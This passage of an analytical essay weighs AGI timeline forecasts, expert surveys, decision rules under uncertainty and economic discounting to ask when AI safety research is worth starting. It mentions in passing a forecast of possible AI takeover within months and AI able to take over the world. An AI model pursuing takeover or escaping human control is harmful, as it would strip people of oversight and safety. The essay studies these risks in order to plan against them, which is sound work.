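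A line between the median 10% date and the median 50% date may describe nobody's opinion, because the expert in the middle of the group on one date may be near the edge on the other. Medians also hide minority views. If one expert in three is certain that AGI will come by 2030 and the other two are certain that it won't come before 2100, the median date is after 2100, although the average probability of arrival by 2034 is one in three. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their medians. "Never" made up 4% of the answers for a 50% chance, too few to move the date much, but 16.5% of those for a 90% chance.

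The table gives the 10% dates without interpolation. The latest is 2028, and the most-cited authors gave 2024, ten years after 2014. The typical respondent in every one of these polls gave AGI at least a one-in-ten chance of arriving within fifteen years. Brooks and Ng, who both thought AGI was centuries away, were far from the middle of any of these groups, though many AI@50 participants held similar views.

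### Who answered

People who go to a conference on AGI tend to think AGI is coming. Sandberg and Bostrom called their own participants "an already self-selected group" and told readers to be very cautious about the results. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* makes the same point about the 21 people surveyed in Washington. People who work on AGI also tend, like most people, to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But they have thought about the question more than other AI researchers have, so excluding their answers to reduce bias would also remove useful knowledge.

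The most-cited authors are a better sample, but 71 of the 100 did not reply. Some people stayed away because they thought the survey was foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been invited to take part, told Müller and Bostrom that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them most-cited authors, and got three more answers. The two from most-cited authors gave earlier dates than was typical of that group, and the one from the philosophy conference gave a later date than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign here that people who had not replied were more sceptical, but three answers are too few to show it either way.

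If the 71 authors who did not respond all saw no chance of AGI by 2034, and the 29 who did respond each gave it a 25% chance, the average across all 100 would still be about 7%. That assumption about the non-respondents surely makes the average too low, because at least two of them turned out to be optimists when pressed.

Robin Hanson got much later dates by asking a different question. Over several years he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%, and of the six experts who commented on whether progress was speeding up, only one thought it was. At 10% every twenty years, reaching human ability would take two centuries. Hanson's method has the advantage that researchers know the history of their subfield better than they know the future of AI. But it assumes that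 progress will stay steady for two hundred years and that experts can tell what 10% of the way to human ability looks like. A much larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and at first glance AI Impacts saw no sign of such long timelines in the answers, though nobody had analysed them carefully.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out in 2016 to challenge Müller and Bostrom's results. He polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for distinguished research, and 80 of them (41%) responded. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

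The fellows Etzioni polled were a more distinguished sample than most, and their answers deserve weight. But he asked them about superintelligence, which goes well beyond human-level AI, and his "more than 25 years" option began in 2041. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey put even odds of human-level AI at 2050 and thought superintelligence might well take another thirty years, so most of them would presumably have chosen that option too. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's argument about the danger did not depend on an early date. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not how dangerous it would be, so his poll could not support his conclusion about the threat.

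The most sceptical readings of the evidence give similar figures: 7% of votes for a date within 25 years at AI@50, 7.5% in Etzioni's poll, and about 7% from the most-cited authors if everyone who didn't respond was a complete sceptic. The similarity is partly coincidence, since a share of people is not a probability and the questions differed. Still, someone in 2014 who took the surveys at face value would have put the chance of AGI by 2034 between 20% and 40%, and someone who discounted them heavily would have struggled to justify a figure much below 5%.

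### Unreliable forecasts

The other argument for dismissing the surveys was that nobody, including experts, can forecast AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of AI's arrival. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Müller and Bostrom accept this and warn in their own paper that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead "no matter at what point in time one asks".

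A later survey gives more reason for doubt. In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers were asked when machines would outdo people. Their median date was at least 2056 when the question was about every task and at least 2106 when it was about every occupation, although the two achievements are nearly the same. The change of wording moved the forecast by about fifty years, which is longer than the 36 years between 2014 and 2050, the date many experts favoured.

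The same researchers did better at predicting when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those predictions with events six years later and found that, on the broadest view, the researchers had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress. This counts against the idea that AI researchers are hopelessly optimistic about their field, though it doesn't show that their AGI forecasts are right.

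Unreliable forecasts are a reason to expect AGI later only if they are usually too early. The founders of the field were too optimistic. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes Herbert Simon saying in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create. But the typical respondent to Michie's 1972 poll expected to wait fifty years, longer than most respondents to the surveys forty years later. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this one poll had 63 respondents, while a collection of other predictions held only eleven from before 1980. Early researchers' reputation for wild optimism may therefore owe a lot to a few famous men.

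If forecasts are uninformative, they give no reason to move the date in either direction. Someone who says "25 years" whenever asked has told us very little about when AGI will come, so we should rely less on the answer and spread our probability over more dates, both earlier and later. Replacing 25 years with two hundred would mean trusting another forecast, and Ng had no better record at predicting AGI than the people surveyed.

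Widening a forecast can raise the probability it gives to an early arrival. Suppose someone's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation (a measure of its width) of ten years. The chance of arrival by 2034 is about 5%. If they then decide AI forecasts are unreliable and double the standard deviation to twenty years, the chance rises to about 21%. To bring it back to 5% without narrowing the curve, they would have to move the centre to about 2066.

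There was a case for a somewhat later date than the surveys gave, because enthusiasts were over-represented in them. But to make a strong case for delaying safety research, a sceptic had to claim both that AGI was much further off than most respondents thought and that the date was fairly certain. Nothing in the record of AI forecasting supported that much confidence, and the many failed predictions were a reason to distrust it.

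### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Experts still disagree, more than the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts gave forecasts in April and May for AGI under a demanding definition. It had to be a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The panel also included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and their median date was 2047.

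These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that assumption holding gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The Winter Intelligence participants also gave 2050 as their median in 2011, when it was 39 years away. In 2026 it is 24 years away, and AI predictions have always tended to cluster at almost exactly that distance.

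The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much earlier arrival. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November.

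The panel answered before METR published that estimate, so part of the gap may come from timing. The panel had also underestimated near-term progress. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. On May 8, while the panel was still answering, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts also change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In Mowshowitz's review of the reactions to METR's estimate, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and a section covers the many people who remain sceptical.

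The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It judged none of them reliable enough to rule early AGI in or out.

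## How should uncertainty about the date change the decision?

Two forecasts can have the same average date and still justify different decisions. In case A, AGI will arrive in exactly 50 years. In case B, there is a 20% chance that it will arrive in 10 years and an 80% chance that it will arrive in 60, which also averages 50. Suppose safety research takes 20 years. In case A, researchers can wait 30 years to start and still finish on time. In case B, the same wait carries a 20% chance that AGI will arrive before the research starts.

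The chance that AGI arrives in 10 years is a reason to start a 20-year project today, unless half-finished research is worthless. If it is worthless, people could plan only for the late arrival and wait 40 years. Suppose instead that each year of work, up to twenty, adds five percentage points to the chance of avoiding a disaster. Starting today then gives a 50% chance if AGI comes early and a 100% chance if it comes late, or 90% overall. Waiting ten years gives no protection against an early arrival and reduces the overall chance to 80%. Each year of delay in the first decade of case B therefore lowers the chance by one percentage point, while in case A the first thirty years of delay don't lower it.

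If ten years pass in case B without AGI, everyone will know that it is coming in year 60 and can relax until year 40. Real forecasts spread the probability more smoothly and never give such a clear signal. But the surveys before 2015 were much closer to case B than case A, because the typical respondent thought AGI was decades away from a 50% chance but gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within fifteen years.

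### Dividing the work between early and late arrival

Ord had credited Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, with the idea of early research as a hedge. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this idea. He assumed that safety research was valuable and asked how to divide it between two scenarios, AGI within 20 years and AGI in 20 to 70 years. He left out later arrivals because he thought current work would matter less to them.

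If AGI is coming late, there is time to recruit people and let the field grow. If it is coming early, researchers have to work on the technical problems directly, perhaps by guessing what kind of AI will arrive so that they have at least some cases solved. The value of a little extra work on either scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought a late arrival much more likely. He asked whether extra work on the early scenario could be so much more likely to make the difference that it outweighed this.

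He assumed that research has logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. This assumption comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is. His earlier essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagines a problem that people solve only after putting in a certain amount of work. Planners can estimate that amount fairly well for giving every child a laptop, but nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten for fusion power or for writing down what humans value. The essay's rough test for such ignorance is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the right amount.

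Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Someone with no idea where in that span the answer lies can divide it into four tenfold ranges and give each a 25% probability. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds the same amount but takes a thousand times as much work. In general, if x and y are the smallest and largest plausible amounts of work, the chance of success after z researcher-years is log(z/x) divided by log(y/x). The value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/z, so it is ten times as high when the total is 100 as when the total is 1,000.

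How much an extra year of safety work matters depends on how much people will have done in total by the time AGI arrives, including work that nobody has started yet. If AGI comes in 15 years, far fewer people will have worked on safety than if it comes in 50, so each extra year of work matters more.

Logarithmic returns are only an approximation, which, according to the essay, breaks down when part of a job requires a known amount of work. If a safety measure needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, the first few hundred may achieve nothing by themselves. In that case, the sceptic would be right to disregard scenarios in which AGI arrives too early for the testing to be finished.

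Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute to estimate four ratios.

| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival, compared with late | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| How well aimed today's work is for early arrival, compared with late | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the time AGI arrives, late compared with early | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
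| Work done so far, late compared with early | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

His first model counts only the direct value of research and multiplies the first three medians: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. On these figures, extra work aimed at early arrival is worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival, although early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. The 1.5 reflects what Ord called nearsightedness, and the 10 reflects how little time others will have to join in if arrival is early.

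In the second model, work attracts more work. If the effort on a problem grows exponentially, adding 1% to it today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, so work on early arrival no longer gains an advantage from the shortage of time. It keeps a smaller advantage because people have done less of it so far, and 1% of a small total is easier to add. The result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

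The inputs are too weak to treat 3.3 as a measurement. At most a handful of people supplied each number, they all worked at an institute that already took the danger seriously, and they had discussed only the first ratio beforehand. The first model gives 0.12 if we combine the lowest estimates and 153 if we combine the highest. The second model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

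Both models support preparing for an early arrival only if it is likely enough. If we keep the other medians and assume that AGI arrives within 70 years, early-arrival work is the better choice in the first model when the chance of arrival in the first 20 years is above about 6%, and in the second when it is above 25%. The institute's own median implies a chance of 18%. The surveys imply a higher chance if taken at face value, and about 7% on the most sceptical reading.

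The models assume that safety research has some use, so they can't refute someone who thinks it is useless. They do count against the argument that AGI will probably come late, so nobody needs to prepare for it coming early. Even the figure of 0.66 favours recruiting and training people today, so that they are ready if AGI comes late, over waiting.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates how quickly donors should spend their money, given AGI timelines, the growth of their capital and the diminishing returns to research. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were actually spending at most 3%. Forecast timelines had shortened by 2022, so these percentages can't be applied to 2014. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than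 spending just the interest, so on these assumptions a donor who got the timing somewhat wrong would not lose much.

### When nobody can agree on the probabilities

These calculations all require a probability of early arrival, but under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI regulation as such a case and argues that governments need to be able to act early, scale up their actions, and adapt them quickly as conditions change.

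Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that if AGI arrives early and no one has prepared, the loss is 100. A small research programme costs 1 and prevents 20 of that loss, while a crash programme costs 30 and prevents 60. If AGI arrives late, people will have time to do the work later, so starting now prevents no extra loss. The table gives the total loss for each choice, including the cost of any programme. Regret is the difference between a choice's total loss and that of the best choice in the same circumstances.

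| Choice | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Small programme | 81 | 1 | 11 |
| Crash programme | 70 | 30 | 30 |

One approach is to work out the expected loss from each choice at every probability an informed person might hold. Waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of early arrival is below 5%, the small programme does between 5% and 72.5%, and the crash programme does above that. If informed opinion runs from 7% to 40%, everyone should support the small programme, despite disagreeing widely about the date. If some credible people say 2%, they should prefer waiting, and there is no longer agreement. A cautious decision-maker might then judge each choice by the opinion that makes it look worst, which is 40% for all three. The small programme does best on this test, with an expected loss of 33, compared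 with 40 for waiting and 46 for the crash programme.

A second rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 100, 81 and 70, so the rule selects the crash programme. The rule is impractical for setting a research budget because it ignores probability, and would select the crash programme even if the chance of early arrival were one in a million.

A third rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. That is the small programme, with a worst-case regret of 11, compared with 30 for each of the other two options. This rule is less extreme than preparing for the worst, but it also ignores probability, so it would select the small programme even at a probability of one in a million.

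Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the last approach looks for a plan that does tolerably well in every plausible future. The small programme costs almost nothing if AGI comes late and is much better than no preparation if AGI comes early, though someone who knew the date would never choose it.

So in this example, waiting is better only if the chance of early arrival is below 5%. That result depends on my numbers, which I chose to make the research worth having if AGI comes early. If the small programme could prevent a loss of only half a unit, it would cost more than it could save, and all of these rules would reject it.

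In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) favour plans that hold up across many futures. They consider the common argument that people should plan for an early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much, but object that this reasoning "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Premature regulation can also do damage that is hard to see, by favouring large companies over new ones, obstructing defensive uses of AI, and discouraging research that nobody will know they missed.

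They recommend investing in things that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. They think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. They point out that defence planners prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. They concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI is only a few years away.

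In 2014 the same test would have favoured training researchers and studying how machine learning systems go wrong, because both would have been useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2070. It would have counted against writing detailed rules for AI companies, which would have been premature in most futures.

### Broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 and argued for "broad timelines". Experts with different kinds of knowledge still disagree about when AI will transform the world, and most of those who publish their probabilities spread them over decades. Ord concludes that everyone else should do the same. That August, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he forecast when there would be AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that had doubled the pace of science and technology. His median was 2038, and his 80% range ran from about three years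 away to more than a hundred.

Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient. He compares the minister's position to that of a town beside a volcano, which some experts think could erupt within a year and others think will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the second group is. It can't just pick the experts it likes best. The range of expert opinion in 2015 included both 2030 and Ng's "hundreds of years".

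Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until AI is about to transform the world, when only crude emergency measures will be possible. Sarma and colleagues agree that waiting for a consensus is not viable, because experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter.

Most of the interview's practical advice, however, is for people who have become too sure that AGI is close. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. If it would do ten times as much good as a quicker project, that loss hardly matters. By the same arithmetic, a plan in 2014 that needed twenty years to produce results, such as building a research field, kept 60% to 80% of its value if the chance of AGI by 2034 was 20% to 40%. Expecting AGI to arrive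 late was a good reason to choose slower safety projects, but not to neglect safety research altogether.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's argument but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people are working on it, the work is easier to target, and he thinks an early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects most of this work to remain useful if AGI comes late. Ord accepted nearly all of this but said there were exceptions, such as a person with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035, who should probably keep pursuing it. He added that governments were making a bigger mistake in the opposite direction, by paying far too little attention to early arrival.

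Greenblatt's point about usefulness matters for the decision in 2014. If work aimed at an early arrival keeps most of its value when AGI comes late, preparing for an early arrival costs less than my example suggests, because some of the money would be well spent either way. If it doesn't, the cost is the full price of the programme. Research on a particular AI design might become obsolete, but the researchers would keep their training.

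According to the interviewer's summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord wants somebody to be working on each plausible timeframe but does not think every individual has to hedge. One researcher can reasonably bet a career on AGI arriving in 2060, but it would be a mistake for the whole field to make the same bet.

The summary also lists, among fourteen common errors, choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. Ord had described how an author would feel if transformative AI arrived while their finished manuscript was still with the publisher. He thinks people avoid long projects because they dread feeling like "a chump", but avoiding that feeling is not a recognised principle of rational choice.

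He means the emotion, not the formal rule about regret. But both have the same fault, since they depend on how bad a mistake would be and not on how likely it is. The emotion can also push either way. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it discouraged people from preparing for an early AGI. Someone might be right to give early arrival a 1% chance, but in most of the other 99 cases the work would look pointless afterwards, and the chance would seem to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on that. In 2026 Ord saw the same fear discouraging people from preparing for a late AGI. The fear changes with whichever forecast is fashionable, so it is a poor guide to the date.

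### Is 10% a tiny probability?

If the stakes are high enough, multiplying them by even a tiny probability gives a large number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who promises a reward so enormous that it outweighs any doubt about whether he will pay. A critic could say that the case for early safety research works the same way, with human extinction in place of the reward.

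A 10% chance of early AGI is far higher than the chance that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise. People routinely insure their houses against fire, though the chance of one is well under 1% a year. But a critic can fairly reply that early AGI is not itself the disaster, so we must also multiply by the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe and the chance that the research would prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is 8%, as the most-cited AI researchers estimated, and a research programme had a 1% chance of preventing it, the three chances multiply to 0.008%, or one in 12,500. If a hundred people do the research, each person's share is about one in 1.25 million.

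Each person's chance is so small mainly because a hundred people share the work. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, many worthwhile joint efforts would end, because each member would consider their own contribution too small to count. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole. A one in 12,500 chance of saving seven billion people is equivalent, on average, to saving 560,000.

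The 1% is the weakest number in this calculation, since it is only a guess. If the real figure were ten thousand times smaller, the average would fall to 56 people, and the critic would have a strong case. But that case would rest on the very low number, as with Ng's one-in-ten-million estimate of the danger, and a long timeline is not evidence for a number that low.

### Could early work do harm?

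People who are unsure when AGI will arrive may also be unsure whether safety research makes a good outcome more likely. A method for controlling AI may make it more useful, and so speed up its development. Public warnings about AGI may attract ambitious people who want to build it. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early arrival grew too large and seemed too confident, it would look silly if AGI did not arrive early, and people would then be less willing to listen to the case for preparing for a late arrival. He thought researchers could guard against this.

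This objection can change the decision. Suppose the small programme in my example has a 60% chance of preventing 20 of the loss from an early arrival and a 40% chance of adding 20 to it. On average it prevents only 4, so it is worth its cost only if the chance of early arrival is above 25%, instead of 5%. If it is as likely to do harm as good, it is not worth its cost however likely early arrival is. A sceptic who accepted every survey of the time could have defended waiting on these grounds.

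But the sceptic would need a reason to think harm was nearly as likely as benefit, and ignorance isn't one. If uncertainty about side effects were a reason to avoid every action, it would also be a reason to avoid waiting, which might leave companies with nobody to ask when their systems start to misbehave, or let the first people to build AGI set the standards for it.

The risk of harm also depends on the kind of work. A law passed in 2014 to control machines that nobody had yet built could have caused problems for years, because legislators are usually slow to repeal bad laws. A publicity campaign is also hard to reverse. A dozen researchers studying why machine learning systems pursue the wrong goals had fewer ways to do harm, and they could have withheld a result or changed direction if they found that their work was making things worse.

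## Should a distant catastrophe count for less?

The examples so far have counted a catastrophe in sixty years as just as bad as one in ten. But when governments decide whether to build a flood barrier or cut carbon emissions, they usually apply a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce a future cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. If the same rule applies to AI, the Oxford academic who called runaway superintelligence "a second half of the 21st century problem" may have had a respectable economic argument for leaving it off the list.

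### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually work out the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which we value a benefit less only because it comes later. The second term allows for future people being richer, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

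Economists who accept the formula still disagree about its inputs, which Hilary Greaves compares in *Discounting for climate change*. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used 0.1% for pure time preference, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. Stern called for immediate, widespread emissions cuts and Nordhaus for a gradual increase in effort, almost entirely because their discount rates differed. American governments have valued the damage from a ton of carbon at anything from $7 or less to $190, and the Cato Institute attributes much of the variation to the discount rate.

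The table gives the value today of a future harm of 100.

| Discount rate | Harm in 30 years | Harm in 100 years | Harm in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | 37 | 5 |
| 3% | 41 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 23 | 0.8 | 0.00004 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a catastrophe thirty years away keeps about two-fifths of its weight, which might justify a smaller research budget but not neglect. A catastrophe three hundred years away keeps only about one part in 7,000. Discounting therefore gives someone who believed Ng's "hundreds of years" a much stronger case for neglect than it gives someone who accepted the surveys. In 2014, the most-cited AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Discounted to 2014 at the same rate, a harm of 100 in 2050 counts as 35, and the same harm in 2075, well into the academic's second half of the century, counts as about 17.

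Even these figures discount too heavily if the catastrophe is human extinction. Growth accounts for 1.3 of the 1.4 percentage points in Stern's rate and for 4 of the 5 in Nordhaus's. They include growth because a thousand pounds matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but being killed is no less bad for the rich. Economists who value deaths in money can reach the same conclusion, because richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk of death. The money value of a lost life therefore rises with income, which offsets the discount for growth.

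The formula also applies only to projects too small to change how rich the future will be. If an AI catastrophe left its survivors poorer than we are, g would be negative, and the harm would count for more than the same harm today. The growth term still applies to milder failures, such as an accident that costs a rich future economy some of its income.

Without growth, Stern and Nordhaus are much closer together. Seen from 2014, a harm of 100 in 2050 is worth 96 at Stern's pure time preference of 0.1%, 70 at Nordhaus's 1%, and 49 at 2%, the highest value in Greaves's comparison. Over three hundred years the gap is still very large, with values of 74, 5 and 0.3.

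### Does lateness itself matter?

In 1925 Ramsey told a private discussion society in Cambridge that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound interest was "almost nothing". Three years later, he called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, wonders whether Ramsey had changed his mind or was only being careful about what he said in an academic journal. Dasgupta prefers a third explanation, from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey was giving his own discount rate to his friends and the public's rate in the journal. The two rates are compatible, because a person can care little about the far future and still think that governments should not ignore it.

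The basic argument against pure time preference is that the date of an event has no bearing on how much it hurts. The economist Tyler Cowen added another argument. In Greaves's presentation of it, a woman called Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and it would make no difference to anyone else, so it is surely better for her to live later. But at a pure time preference of 1% a year, a life a century later counts for only 37% as much, so she would have to be almost three times as well off to make up for the delay.

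Pure time preference also has strange implications for the past. If it applies in both directions, a death in the Middle Ages was far worse than a death today. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their own decisions. A planner in 2014 with a 2% annual rate gives a disaster in 2050 about half weight, while knowing that in 2050 everyone, including the planner, will give it full weight.

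On the other side, Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel-winning economist, thought that people may care more about their own generation, just as they may about their own families. He also calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a pure time preference of zero would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for richer descendants. This is a serious objection to using a zero rate to set national saving, but it has little force against AI safety research, which cost the world very little in 2014.

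Moral philosophers broadly agree that pure time preference should be zero, but Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may have neglected the kind of personal loyalty Arrow had in mind. Parfit had objected that such loyalties give no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy a bicycle for his own daughter and not for a stranger's, but hardly knowing the stranger's family does not entitle him to leave a loaded gun in their garden. This objection applies better to AI than to asteroids, because people would have built the AI that did the damage.

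Nordhaus thinks economists should base the discount rate on real market returns on investment, which he puts at around 6%, and he accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". One argument for using market rates is that money which could earn 6% elsewhere should not go into a project that earns less. This is a reason to consider investing now and spending later, but it doesn't make a later death less bad. The other argument is that market rates show how much people care about the future, and a democratic government should respect their choice. But a saver who wants 6% is mostly moving money between earlier and later parts of their own life. Someone who will be born in 2040 has no influence on the rate, and the economist Arthur Pigou thought governments had a duty to act as trustees for such people.

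Public attitudes to future deaths are hard to turn into a single discount rate, so someone who wants to follow public preferences could defend almost any rate. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25% a year and lives saved in 100 years at 8%. At those rates, one life today is worth 87 lives in 20 years, or about 2,200 in a century. Yet governments also require that nuclear waste have very little chance of leaking for ten thousand years, and Arrow points out that this makes sense only if they hardly discount at all.

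People who cared only about their own generation still had a reason to worry about AI in 2014, because more than half of those alive then could expect to live to 2050. Baum similarly argues that most global catastrophes could happen soon enough to harm people already alive. He cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that some precautions against extinction are worth taking even if we value only the present generation and the next.

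Pure time preference matters most to people who value the very long run. Ord calculates that at a rate of 1% a year, damage that starts in 500 years and continues for a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today. He was therefore surprised that pure time preference cancels out in the economist Charles Jones's comparison of AI's economic gains with its risk of extinction. A high rate reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy, but it also reduces the value of the growth that AI would bring. Discounting therefore does little to support Nicholas Agar's worry that safety fears might delay the benefits of AI.

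### Uncertain rates and uncertain dates

These disputes leave us unsure which discount rate to use. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed that this uncertainty raises the weight of the far future.

Suppose discount rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. We should average the present values they give, not the rates themselves. A harm of 100 in a century is worth 37 today at 1% and 0.8 at 5%. The average is about 19, equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7%. If we averaged the rates instead, we would use 3%, and the harm would be worth 5. Over three hundred years, the two values are 5 and 0.00004. Their average is 2.5, equivalent to a single rate of 1.2%, and is about 180 times the value at 3%.

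Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. For a catastrophe far enough in the future, the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average present value, so the result is roughly half of what the 1% case gives. The further ahead we look, the closer the combined rate comes to the lowest one we think possible. Several governments use lower rates for the distant future. Britain's 2003 guidance recommended 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away, 1.5% for those 201 to 300 years away, and 1% for anything later.

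Christian Gollier, another economist, found a puzzle in this result. Weitzman averaged what a future pound is worth today. Averaging what a pound today will be worth in the future looks just as reasonable, but then the combined rate rises over time towards the highest possible value. According to Greaves, most economists who have since worked on the puzzle think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why and about exactly when it holds.

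Weitzman was mainly concerned with uncertainty about future returns on investment. Some philosophers would treat ethical uncertainty the same way, though others reject this. If pure time preference is equally likely to be zero or 2%, a harm of 100 in three hundred years counts as about 50 today, compared with 5 at the average rate of 1%. On this approach, even a fairly small chance that Ramsey was right in 1928 would keep us from disregarding the far future.

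Averaging works in much the same way when we know the rate but not the date. The present value of a harm falls quickly in the early decades and slowly afterwards, so a harm with an uncertain date counts for more, on average, than one certain to come on the average date. In the earlier example, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 10 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 60. If it causes a harm of 100 on arrival, then at a 3% discount rate that harm counts for 74 today if it comes early and 17 if it comes late, or 28 on average. Discounting it from the average date, 50 years away, would give 23.

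The difference is much larger for someone who thinks AGI is centuries away but isn't certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives in 30 years and a 90% chance that it arrives in 330. The average is 300 years, and a harm of 100 at that date, discounted at 3% a year, counts as 0.01 today. Discounting the two dates separately gives about 4, nearly three hundred times as much, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of early arrival. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the danger by discounting it only if they were nearly sure that AGI would not come early.

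### Something else might happen first

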